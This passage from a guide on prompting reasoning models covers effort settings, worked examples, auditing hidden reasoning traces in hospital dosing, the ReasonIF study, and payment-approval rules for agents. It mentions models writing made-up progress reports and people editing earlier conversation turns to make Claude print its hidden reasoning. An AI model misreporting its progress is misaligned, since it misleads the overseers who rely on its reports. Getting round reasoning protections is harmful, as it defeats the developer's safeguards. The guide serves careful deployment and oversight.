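Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for a rule. Its example prompt explains that a text-to-speech program will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce ellipses, which is stronger than simply forbidding them. A hospital could add to its allergy rule that nurses may act on a draft immediately, which might help the model recognise that a dose labelled "provisional" also breaks the rule.

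One of Anthropic's sample instructions tells Claude Fable 5 to check each claim in a progress report against the output of a software tool and to identify anything it hasn't verified. Anthropic reports that this nearly eliminated made-up progress reports in its tests, even on tasks designed to produce them, but it gives no numbers.

Anthropic's guidance still includes step-by-step prompting as a fallback when thinking is off. The developer asks the model to think through the problem first, then put its final answer between markers that software can find. This applies to fewer models than it used to, as the table of recent models shows.

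| Can a developer switch thinking off? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No | Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| At some effort settings | Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | |
| Yes | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 falls between these rows. At high effort or below, a developer can stop it from thinking before it answers, but it still writes progress updates between tool calls.

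Deployers who choose a small, fast model for routine work may therefore still find chain-of-thought prompting useful. Those who choose the most capable models mostly can't follow the advice in earlier sections to compare results with and without thinking. The closest test they can run is to compare results at low and high effort.

### Do worked examples still help?

OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how much they emphasize examples. For its o-series models, OpenAI recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few only if the output has complex requirements. For GPT-5.6, it advises keeping an example if it expresses a product requirement or corrects a weakness found in testing. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and says they also shape how Claude approaches similar problems in its thinking. It recommends examples that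 show the problem, the method and the expected answer.

Independent tests support the cautious view more, at least for accuracy. Five worked examples lowered o1-preview's score on medical exam questions, and Wang, Liang and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes copied steps from a similar-looking case. Newer models may handle examples better, but they still learn false rules from them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the pseudoscience test by Li, Liu and colleagues.

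These results concern finding the right answer, whereas the companies mostly recommend examples for controlling form. A deployer might therefore keep the example that ends in "CANNOT TELL", because it shows when to decline, and drop one that only demonstrates multiplication. The deployer can then test the remaining examples with and without their written working to see whether it helps.

OpenAI warns that examples can produce poor results if they don't match the instructions closely. Suppose the instructions ask for the volume to two decimal places, but an example rounds 11.25 ml to 11.5 ml because it was written for an earlier syringe marked every half millilitre. A reasoning model may then use part of its trace trying to reconcile the conflicting rules.

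### Reasoning effort

Users once asked for more thinking in the prompt, but now they mostly use an effort setting. OpenAI's effort values run from "none" to "max", though not every model offers all of them. Anthropic has five levels, from "low" to "max", but it introduced the setting as a trial feature with three levels, only on Claude Opus 4.5. On models that always think, effort is now the main control over how deeply they think. OpenAI tells developers that they don't need to write "think harder" when using GPT-5.6's "pro" mode, in which the model does extra work before answering.

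Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about problems that are hard enough, but less than at higher levels. A developer who needs a firm ceiling has to limit total output tokens. That limit covers both the thinking and the answer, so a tight one can cut off a response before it gives the answer, such as a recommended dose.

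According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort influences not only thinking but also how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user. Higher effort therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent more cautious. It may lead the agent to check a medication record more thoroughly, but also to take more actions before a pharmacist sees any of them.

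At low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, in long prompts for agents. Anthropic recommends high effort on that model for strict instruction following. OpenAI cautions in its guide to GPT-5.5 that higher effort can make results worse if the instructions conflict or the model has no clear stopping point. In independent tests by Kelly and colleagues, higher effort made several models more consistent but left two Gemini models about the same.

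The default reasoning effort can change when a deployer upgrades the model, even if the prompt stays the same. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort unless the developer chooses another level, but Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium. A hospital that moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the level would lower the effort without noticing, so deployers should set it explicitly. They should also repeat their tests after each upgrade, because the same level can mean different amounts of thinking on different models.

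A prompt can still influence how often Claude thinks, although Anthropic's *Steering thinking* recommends lowering the effort level first. Wording has less influence on Claude Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, an instruction to answer directly didn't stop that model from thinking. Effort barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's replies, so a forty-word limit still belongs in the prompt.

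### Auditing a model whose reasoning is hidden

An application that uses Claude never receives the raw reasoning trace. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty block. The empty block is the default on its newer models, so a hospital that wants summaries for audits has to turn them on in advance. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's hosted models won't offer the raw trace "for the time being", whereas deployers can read the raw trace from its open-weight gpt-oss models.

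A summary is weaker evidence than a trace because it can leave out the detail that decided the answer. In Young's tests, models mentioned an influential hint far less often in their final answers than in their full traces, but Young didn't test summaries.

Anthropic hides Claude's reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, in which another developer trains its own model on Claude's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people have edited the earlier part of a conversation and got Claude to print its reasoning. The company now encrypts the reasoning and, on several models, lets only the account that produced it, or a linked account, use it in later requests. An outside auditor cannot read the reasoning, even with a complete transcript.

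These protections also affect the test in which an auditor deletes the allergy entry and reruns the case. On Claude Fable 5.2, changing an earlier message in a continuing conversation produces an error unless the developer agrees to have the affected reasoning removed. If both the chart and the reasoning change, the auditor can't tell which change altered the answer. Starting a new conversation with the altered chart is a cleaner test.

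Asking the model to write its reasoning in the answer may not work either, because several Claude models can refuse such a request and label the refusal `reasoning_extraction`. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists common triggers, including a scratchpad that the model must fill in before answering, a "reasoning" field in JSON output, and a request for the reasoning in full. The triggering wording may also be in a skill or a tool description. Anthropic's earlier *Extended thinking tips* addressed the opposite problem, explaining to developers how to stop Claude from repeating its thinking in the answer.

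So a chain-of-thought prompt that was good practice in 2022 can make a 2026 model refuse to answer. The `working` field in the earlier dose schema isn't on Anthropic's list, but it is similar enough to what is listed to be worth testing before use. A field called `calculation`, for the formula and the numbers used, is safer because it concerns the dose rather than the model's private reasoning.

The refusal arrives as a normal response with a special status, so a program that checks only for errors could treat it as a completed review with nothing to report. The hospital's software should check for that status and send the case to a pharmacist. Anthropic doesn't recommend another model for retrying refusals in this category, so the developer has to change the prompt.

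Deployers may still ask Claude for a short explanation of its answer, the evidence behind it, or a summary of the actions it took. For the dose, a request could read:

> Give the volume, the formula and the values you used. Quote the chart entry for each value, with its date. Name the hospital rule that allows or forbids the dose.

An auditor can check every item in that list against the chart, the rulebook or a calculator. None of the items prove how the model reached its answer, because the model writes the explanation after thinking. An organisation has a reason to choose an open-weight model, even a less capable one, if it needs to study complete traces, for instance to find out why a model treats one group of patients differently from another.

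### Can a prompt shape the trace itself?

Some deployers may want the reasoning to follow rules, such as being in French so that local staff can read it. *ReasonIF* tested how well six open-weight reasoning models follow such rules. Its 300 items each combine a question in mathematics, science or common sense with one of six kinds of instruction: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with an exact disclaimer, use JSON, write only in capitals, or avoid commas.

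The test applied the same instruction either to the trace or to reasoning that the models had to write out in the visible response. On average, the models followed it in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of visible responses. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 did best on both, with 25.0% and 78.7%.

Compliance varied widely between instructions, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, and every model did so at least 27% of the time. No model produced a reasoning trace in JSON or in all capitals. Yet GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction in 75% of its visible responses, so it was clearly able to write JSON.

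When a model stays within a word limit, the instruction may not be the reason. The researchers set each limit so that about a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary traces would already fall below it. A model with traces of similar length could therefore score about 20% even if the instruction had no effect.

The models also complied less often on harder question sets. The correlation between accuracy and compliance averaged 0.784, but this is a rough estimate because each model's figure comes from only five sets. If the pattern holds, prompts have the least control over the trace in the difficult cases that an auditor would most want to read.

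When a trace broke its instruction, the researchers told the model and let it try again. This raised average compliance by 16.6 points, but every model stayed below 45%. Much of the improvement was on word limits, and the researchers point out that models often wrote less the second time because their earlier reasoning was already in their context.

Training helped somewhat more, but it reduced accuracy. After brief training on traces rewritten to follow instructions, GPT-OSS-20B's compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Longer training raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. The researchers suspect that models ignore such instructions because developers reward them for correct answers and pay little attention to the traces.

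*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that models follow instructions less well in their reasoning than in their answers.

Both findings are about instructions that a program can check, so they offer little evidence about whether a prompt can direct what a model thinks about. Anthropic advises developers to try to direct Claude's thinking, for instance by telling it to reflect on the quality of a tool's results before it continues. A hospital could reasonably tell a model to consider the patient's kidney function, and then check whether the answer does. But it shouldn't rely on an instruction to keep patients' names out of the reasoning. If staff store traces, software should remove the names.

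### A prompt can't enforce a rule

Anthropic publishes instructions to copy into the system prompt of agents that handle money or financial records. The instructions forbid Claude to send or release a payment, even if a person says they have checked and approved it. Claude should prepare the request and leave the release to someone else. This rule deliberately overrides another Anthropic sample, which lets Claude take a risky action once the user agrees.

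Anthropic then describes how to set up the software around those words, depending on what the agent is for:

- If the agent must never pay, the developer leaves out every tool that can move money and supplies one that only puts payments in a queue, where someone else releases them.
- If the only payment tool already waits for a person's approval, the developer adds a separate tool for queuing requests. Otherwise Claude may obey the block, never call the payment tool, and leave the approver with nothing to see.
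- If the agent is meant to pay, the developer deletes the two sentences that forbid it, and a person approves each payment call.

Anthropic states that the block "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", so a person must approve every call to a tool that can move money. The NEVER in the dose prompt doesn't enforce anything either. A model that follows it in 9,990 of 10,000 cases still proposes ten doses too early. If the agent can only draft orders, the pharmacy's software can stop those ten by holding any order whose allergy field is empty.

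Human approval can fail too. Radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice, so the approval screen should show the chart entries next to the order.
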